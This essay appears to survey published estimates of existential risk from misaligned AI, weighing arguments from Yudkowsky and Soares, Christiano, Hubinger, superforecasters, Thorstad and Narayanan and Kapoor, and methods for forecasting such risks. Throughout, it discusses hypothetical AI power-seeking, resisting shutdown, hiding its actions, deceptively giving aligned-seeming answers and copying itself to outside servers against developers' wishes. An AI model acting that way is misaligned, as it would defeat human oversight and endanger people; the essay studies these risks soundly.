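Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares presented their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is about what would happen if somebody used methods like today's to build superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task. They don't claim to know when that will happen, and they call for an international ban because they think people can still prevent it. They don't give separate probabilities for alignment failing and for humanity then losing, but the title's conclusion requires both to be close to certain.

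On alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so that, as Carlsmith also noted, nobody directly controls what goals a system ends up with. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. Developers might correct such mismatches by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can only practise on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

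The evolution analogy doesn't justify near certainty. Soares used a version of it in his review, with condoms as the example, and Carlsmith replied that it is little evidence of what happens when somebody is intelligently trying to avoid the problem. The point about practising on weaker systems is harder to answer, because a method could pass every safe test and still fail at a higher level of capability. But we don't know how often that would happen, and it could be far less than always.

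On disempowerment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can tell that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the related argument that AI could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them might be enough to put it far ahead in capability.

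This argument is persuasive for superintelligence. Carlsmith's fifth premise also covers much weaker systems, so someone could accept the book's argument on this step and still give premise 5 a middling credence. How much the book should raise that credence depends on how quickly APS systems would lead to superintelligence.

### Public estimates in September 2026

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, thinks the transition to superintelligence could be very fast. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three years, which implies about 6% a year in the second and third years. He wrote that most people could die if control were lost, but these estimates are not for extinction. He described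 the numbers as subjective beliefs that don't come from a model capable of giving precise or stable estimates.

He did give an argument in steps. He thought AI might take over all of AI research within several months to several years. Improvements would then supply more and better automated researchers, who could make further improvements. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and he believed the result would be superintelligence. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust.

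By mid-November he was more worried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. His reasons included hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. In 2021 Soares had said that AI would become capable of some kinds of theorem proving only just before the end.

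Christiano's wording was loose, and even 4% is slightly closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. If he meant 10% literally, his odds had moved from 1:24 to 1:9 in about ten weeks. That shift requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which is modest for such rapid progress.

The interview also provided rough figures for two of the steps. Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. According to his interviewer (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he thinks no single current approach to alignment is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. A third times a half is about 17%, which fits his remark that the risk is significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead. Christiano didn't present that calculation, and several approaches used together might work better than any one alone.

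Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a different claim on 8 September in response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and, as Axios reports, wrote: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His figure is a lower limit on the probability of extinction. Gaydio quotes him as adding that the risk from present models is low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising as AI builds smarter versions of itself. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026) that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, but gave no probability.

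Hubinger's post contained no step-by-step calculation. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives some of the reasons for his concern, including the difficulty of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, but readers can't work out from those reasons how he reached 10%.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response, but gives no probabilities for the individual steps.

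| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Argument given with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (2021) | above 77% | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | Steps with probabilities |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | Steps with probabilities |
| MIRI's research leadership | above 90% | Extinction | No date; assumes no aggressive policy response | Steps without probabilities |
| Christiano (September 2026) | 4%, 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year, three years | Steps without probabilities |
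| Hubinger (September 2026) | above 10% | Extinction | Ten years | No steps in the post |

Many of the best-known estimates come with even less supporting detail. Axios lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability like that is "really just making a wild guess". Some people use such figures for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so it makes little sense to average them. The estimates are some evidence that well-informed people are worried, but a reader can't use them to rescore any particular premise.

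## The view that the risk is very low

Superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's premises put the overall risk at 1%. Thorstad, who had the lowest total among the invited reviewers, put it at about one in five million. Their estimates are low because of what they expect to happen after APS systems become feasible, not because they expect AI progress to stall. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and Thorstad gave 75%, both above Carlsmith's 65%.

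### Superforecasters on the six premises

Open Philanthropy commissioned the exercise from Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, under a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters answered almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers, and Good Judgment combined their answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
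|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Their stated total of 1% is higher than the 0.2% in the last row, but either figure is well below Carlsmith's.

On the first three premises, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith, and the product of their probabilities is double his. They gave 90% to strong incentives, ten points above both him and the median reviewer, so their low total is not evidence that companies will lack reasons to build these systems. With the fourth premise included, the products are close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters apparently agreed with Carlsmith that misaligned AI has a roughly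 one in ten chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and almost all of the gap between their totals comes from what they expected to happen next.

The 5% on disempowerment matters most. If Carlsmith had used it in place of his own 40%, his total would have been 0.6%. There is a good case for a low figure. A trillion dollars of damage is only about 1% of world output in 2021. Soares estimates that the coronavirus did ten times as much damage, and governments stayed in charge. But unlike a virus, an AI can plan, and one that had already done so much harm might be able to do far more.

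The superforecasters' answers to other questions in the same project may help explain the 5%. They gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half of what they gave APS systems. So they may have pictured many APS systems as fairly narrow, better than any human at hacking or persuasion but much worse at other things. Such a system would struggle to take over permanently. They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Combined with the 40%, this implies a risk of at least 2.4%, though over a much longer period than Carlsmith's.

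The superforecasters' 40% on premise 6 is harder to defer to. They thought permanent disempowerment would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner gave this premise 50% because he thought the systems people failed to correct would probably have only subtly misaligned values, which might even be better than human ones. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is partly a judgement about what makes a future good, and a strong record on short-range questions about elections or wars gives little authority on that. Replacing the 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises the superforecasters' product to 0.5%.

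Carlsmith moved his estimate a little towards the superforecasters'. The arguments in their written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much weight to give the numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. He had also already allowed for the many thoughtful people who consider AI less dangerous than he does. These are fair reasons not to adopt the 1% outright. But nobody else has a proven record on such questions either, which should make him less sure of his own figure too.

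### Thorstad's case against power-seeking

Thorstad's two lowest scores were 0.1% on alignment and 0.5% on disempowerment. He has since written two papers criticising the case for instrumental convergence.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, that most intelligent agents will actually pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for AI risk needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, and he thinks that is partly because most of us would find it unappealing.

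Thorstad argues in his 2026 paper that the question is whether developers will deploy systems that barely mind disempowering humanity, or that value some other goal so highly that it outweighs the harm. Pointing out that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree isn't enough, he argues, because even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned.

Researchers have found many smaller failures. In one experiment, they rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, they trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer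 whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused because that would cause unnecessary harm.

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. Their agent moves between states, each of which gives it a reward R, and it values rewards less the later they come, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step. They define the power of a state s as

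Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over all possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that enters the shutdown state stays there forever, so the formula gives 0.5, the average reward of a single state. If the agent instead enters a room from which it can go straight to any of nine states and stay there, it will pick the best one, and the highest of nine such random numbers averages 0.9. A patient agent would also prefer the room to shutdown nine times out of ten, because each of the ten states is equally likely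 to be the best. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one state offers every option that another does, possibly after relabelling, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first state as favour the second.

Thorstad answers with an example he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the shutdown state. The agent can never leave Dreamland, and does things there like count sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states, then by the same reasoning a patient agent would choose it over the room about 92% of the time. If agents would behave like that, developers have an easy fix. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that 99 ways of counting sheep are hardly different from being switched off. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown depended on that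 number.

He also imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values over those four outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't make a crime likely. The risk from an AI depends on which values its training will give it, and the theorem doesn't model training.

An earlier theorem, by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, has a similar gap. Their agent allocates resources among regions of a universe, and it will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever it can gain more by using the resources elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. If the agent cared enough about the region where people live, it would bring resources in instead. Thorstad thinks designers could simply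 make sure the agent cares enough, while Soares thinks nobody knows how to do that with today's methods. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, which is the main one between them.

### Whether his objections support such low figures

These objections seriously weaken the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. But Thorstad draws modest conclusions from them, and he doesn't give a probability in either paper. In 2024 he wrote that the theorems don't give "strong direct support" to the argument for AI risk, and he suggested less formal arguments as one way to continue. In 2026 he found the leading informal argument unconvincing too, but allowed that there was more to say about it.

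Refuting an argument for a claim is different from finding evidence against the claim. To go from Carlsmith's 40% on premise 3 to 0.1%, someone would need evidence more than 600 times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. The failure of the theorems is much weaker evidence than that. Suppose there was a 20% chance that somebody would have found a sound proof by now if premise 3 is true, and no chance if it is false. The lack of a proof then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers 40% to 35%. A person who had relied heavily on the theorems should lower their estimate further. Carlsmith's reasons were mostly about how developers train AI, so he would have less to revise.

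GPT-4o's refusal is some evidence that alignment will be manageable. It suggests that a capable system won't misunderstand a request and give everyone cancer as a result. But the refusal does little to distinguish a well-motivated system from a deceptive one, because a system that understood ethics and didn't care about it could give the same answer. Thorstad accepts that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them, and that even current systems are difficult to interpret.

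Garfinkel had similar doubts when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He was sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it, and thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power. He gave premise 3 a 15% chance, which is 150 times Thorstad's figure.

Thorstad's point about degrees of power gives more support to a low score on premise 5. An AI might steal money or resist being switched off without wanting to run the world, just as most thieves have no such ambition. That is a good reason to go below 40%. But premise 5 is about the combined effect of all the misaligned systems, and people could lose control to many systems that each wanted only moderate power.

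If doubts about instrumental convergence explain both of Thorstad's low probabilities, multiplying those probabilities counts the same doubts twice. Premise 5 is conditional on AI systems having already sought power, so those doubts should have much less force there.

A reader who found Thorstad persuasive could use Garfinkel's 15% for alignment and the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment, and keep Carlsmith's other figures. Multiplying these gives 0.24%, or about one in 400. That is very low by the standards of this debate, but roughly 12,000 times Thorstad's estimate. Thorstad's scores date from 2021, when Carlsmith published the reviews, and he may not have meant the later papers to justify them.

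### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts could argue with each other at length. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams and wrote out their reasons.

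The institute could not reward correct predictions of extinction, because no one would be left to pay. It instead offered money for other things, including accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions and arguments that persuaded other participants. It also rewarded people for predicting what the others would forecast, a technique called reciprocal scoring.

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so it would still count as extinction if a few thousand people survived on remote islands.

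The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. For a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. These figures imply that, if such a catastrophe happened, the chance of extinction would be 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The two groups therefore had fairly similar views of what would follow a catastrophe and disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause one. Together with the Good Judgment scores, this suggests that superforecasters can easily imagine AI doing a trillion dollars of damage but expect people to stop it well before it kills hundreds of millions.

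Participants who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. This is a strong argument against extinction but a weak one against Carlsmith's premise 5, because an AI could take control of the world and leave remote villages alone.

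The experts were more pessimistic in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, their median estimate for the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap probably comes from a broader difference in how dangerous people think the world is. The sample also matters, because about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

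### Why the debate changed so few minds

Some of the reasons were practical. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one had forgotten the details of his own forecasts by the time he got feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

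McCluskey also found it hard to explain why he thought AI was different from earlier technologies. Many superforecasters saw the recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and sceptics remembered predictions about the internet's effect on economic growth that hadn't come true. He made headway with one person who thought AI couldn't understand causality by pointing him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, but that person probably had other doubts that never came up. McCluskey didn't notice anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and this apparent lack of experts may have made the superforecasters less inclined to defer.

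Even a better-organised debate might not have helped much, because the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators. If both sides expect the same events, those events will have a likelihood ratio near 1 and won't bring their estimates of the risk closer together.

The dispute was about more than whether AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, and their median for extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most stood by their forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

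The institute then held a smaller debate between 22 people who were either worried about AI or sceptical of the danger. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, neither group changed its estimate much. Resolving one of the best short-term cruxes they found would, on average, close only about one of the 20 percentage points between them.

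The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. So at least some of the people with tiny estimates for this century expect the worst dangers to come later, which might leave more time to prepare.

Very low estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, the institute found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. A member of its staff thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and many experts already had views. That seems right, but nobody has shown how much less susceptible they are. The survey result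 is a reason to be careful about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, even when the forecaster is sure the risk is small.

### What experts thought in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts were asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI. As in the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years.

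The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
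| Tournament AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the panel's slow scenario gives almost the same figures as the tournament's superforecasters, and its rapid scenario almost the same as the tournament's AI experts. The small effect of assuming AGI by 2070 is evidence that the dispute isn't only about the speed of progress, although AGI in 2070 would leave people forty more years to prepare than AGI in 2030. Either way, the bottom row is the relevant one for anyone who expects the rapid scenario, and its figure of 5% by 2050 isn't very low.

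None of these rows measures exactly what Carlsmith estimated. The definition doesn't require the AI to have sought power, so it may include disasters that his argument leaves out. It also excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity.

The panel's forecasts for smaller disasters resemble the Good Judgment scores. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62%, and the public's was 35%. Superforecasters are evidently willing to predict serious harm from AI, and their low estimates are for much larger events.

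Some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a death toll approached 10%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't meet the terms of the question because both models had already been released. It is mild evidence that governments can act quickly, though an order aimed only at foreigners falls far short of one that would stop a dangerous system at home.

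## The view that no usable probability can be given, and the methods offered in reply

Some critics reject both high and low estimates because they think nobody has good enough evidence for either. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using the numbers to justify policy, especially restrictions on developing AI or on releasing models that anyone can download. They accept forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, and they largely agree that a unique event can have a probability. In their view, a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons and shouldn't act on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for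 the evidence.

### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.

Arguing from past cases requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one being forecast. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented in 2015, but a forecaster could still have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For an AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal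 extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these tells us anything about whether somebody will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but their assumptions are much less secure than the asteroid ones, and the comparison has no bearing on loss of control.

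That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, a gap of at least a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

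This criticism applies more strongly to some of Carlsmith's premises than to others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because someone who has predicted earlier milestones well has shown a relevant skill. They could therefore accept some kinds of evidence for premise 1. Nobody has a comparable forecasting record for premise 5, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. But Carlsmith multiplies the premises' probabilities together, so the total can't be more reliable than the least reliable of them.

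Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made the same case more bluntly a week after Evan Hubinger's post about a risk above 10%. She called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash, which are calculated from long records. She also thought that combining experts' guesses would only produce another guess. Her point about the lack of data is fair, but her essay also shows how easily people lose details that affect what a probability means, such as its time frame. Hubinger wrote about the next decade, and Shendruk took that to mean by 2030, which would be a much more alarming claim. She also argued that religious predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because no one would survive to record a correct prediction.

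### Whether a good record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, although it normally is for other forecasts. This is partly because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over, and partly because scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare risks.

They illustrate the scoring problem with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that F would score better, each would have to answer about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident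 mistakes more heavily.

These huge numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 80,000 questions are enough under the Brier score. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, fewer than a thousand are enough. An even simpler check is to look at 300 independent events to which someone gave a 1% chance each. If none of them happens, the forecaster was probably exaggerating, since the chance of that is only 5% if the 1% was right. So forecasters could test whether they exaggerate rare risks in general. They still couldn't be sure that the result applied to AI, and the lack of a reference class seems to me the more serious difficulty.

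Forecasters who always predict that nothing will happen can also have misleadingly good records. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. The first one arrives after 50 years on average, and until then the people who said 2% have a slightly worse record than those who said roughly zero. We therefore can't use a good record on questions that resolve soon to judge whether a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters are too high or too low.

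Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own colleagues. But Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is about how governments should act and has no bearing on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks developers are imposing a danger on everyone else could put the burden of proof on the developers.

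### Why some forecasters give numbers anyway

Hickman (2024), who was then working at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers use phrases like "very unlikely", which readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers don't communicate well either. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Yet everyone could see how unusual her optimism was because she gave a number.

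Mistakes are easier to find in numbers than in phrases like "somewhat more worried", and Hickman's own example contains one. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person gives it 80%, so it would surprise the sceptic far more. After an attack, Hickman has the worried person move to 10.2% and the sceptic to one in a thousand. The sceptic's new figure is too high, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original total. Moving to one in 100,000 after the attack would be consistent with that total.

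Carlsmith's point that decisions imply probabilities also holds for particular policies. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a government counts the catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. If the safeguard costs $10 billion, it is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that turns it down as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that. It might have other reasons, such as a principle about freedom, so we can't infer exactly what its officials believe from its choice.

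The officials don't need an exact figure. Suppose they can say only that the risk is between 0.2% and 5%. The $10 billion safeguard is worth buying even if the risk is only 0.2%. A $1 trillion safeguard with the same effect would be worth buying only if the risk were above 10%, so it isn't worth buying even at 5%. At $100 billion the threshold is 1%, and the officials would have to narrow the range or find some other basis for deciding. A forecaster can also publish a distribution, as Bates did in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, but he preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

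Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position, since they want policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Hickman asks what range they have in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they leave the argument for that to a later essay. Their claim is a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it is open to the same objections as the forecasts they criticise.

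A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a problem that better forecasting alone wouldn't solve, which is that a risk may be low only because people are expected to act against it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact might be low because people would try to deflect it, and it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection because the chance was low. With AI it is hard even to say what doing nothing would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A government choosing a policy needs the probability of harm both with the policy and without it, and a single total like Carlsmith's 5% doesn't provide these.

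Hickman also offers a case where forecasters did well without an obvious reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. Al Jazeera published an article on 9 February saying that Russia would not invade. The case is decent evidence that unique events can be forecast. It is weak evidence that forecasts about 2070 are reliable, because it is only one case and forecasters had fresh news every day about a question that was settled within months.

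### Turning a premise into a forecast

Forecasters who want more reliable estimates usually start by rewriting the claim so that someone can later check whether it came true. The $1 trillion damage threshold in Carlsmith's premise 4 helps, but a forecaster would still need to know who adds up the damage and whether a disaster only partly caused by AI counts. The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe by the share of humanity that dies within five years, which is easier to check.

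The probability of a catastrophe depends greatly on the threshold for calling something one. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts gave a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if business continues as usual. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic in the survey, whereas the institute's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

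Making a question more precise can also make it less interesting. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

The next step is to look for a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for whatever is different this time. If something has happened twice in 40 years, 5% a year is a sensible start. For things that have never happened, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year after n years without the event. No misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. The rule gives a 1.2% chance of that in the next year if we count from the first electronic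 computers, about 80 years ago, and 20% if we count only the three years or so in which people have used AI agents widely. The result depends on which years are relevant, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

Forecasters can get some help in estimating the chance of a distant outcome by building a conditional tree. They choose a question that will resolve soon and estimate the chance of the outcome under each possible answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the chance that an AI will copy itself to outside servers against its developers' wishes by 2030 at 20%. She would raise her estimate of the risk to 13% if this happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent with her original 5%, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. Learning the answer will change her estimate by an average of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points.

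She may learn less on average from a more dramatic event. If she gives the event a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to 50% if it happened, she must lower her estimate to about 4.5% if it doesn't, so her estimate moves by only 0.9 percentage points on average. Once she has found a useful question, she can ask what would matter next if the answer were yes, and add that as another branch.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected conditional forecasts of this kind from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Nobody can check the 1.5% directly, but researchers can give a model the test,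 so readers know when the higher figure applies. In *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, mixed teams of experts and professional forecasters estimated the chance of policy responses, such as limits on computing power, with and without an earlier event like a warning shot. These estimates are close to what a reader needs to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises.

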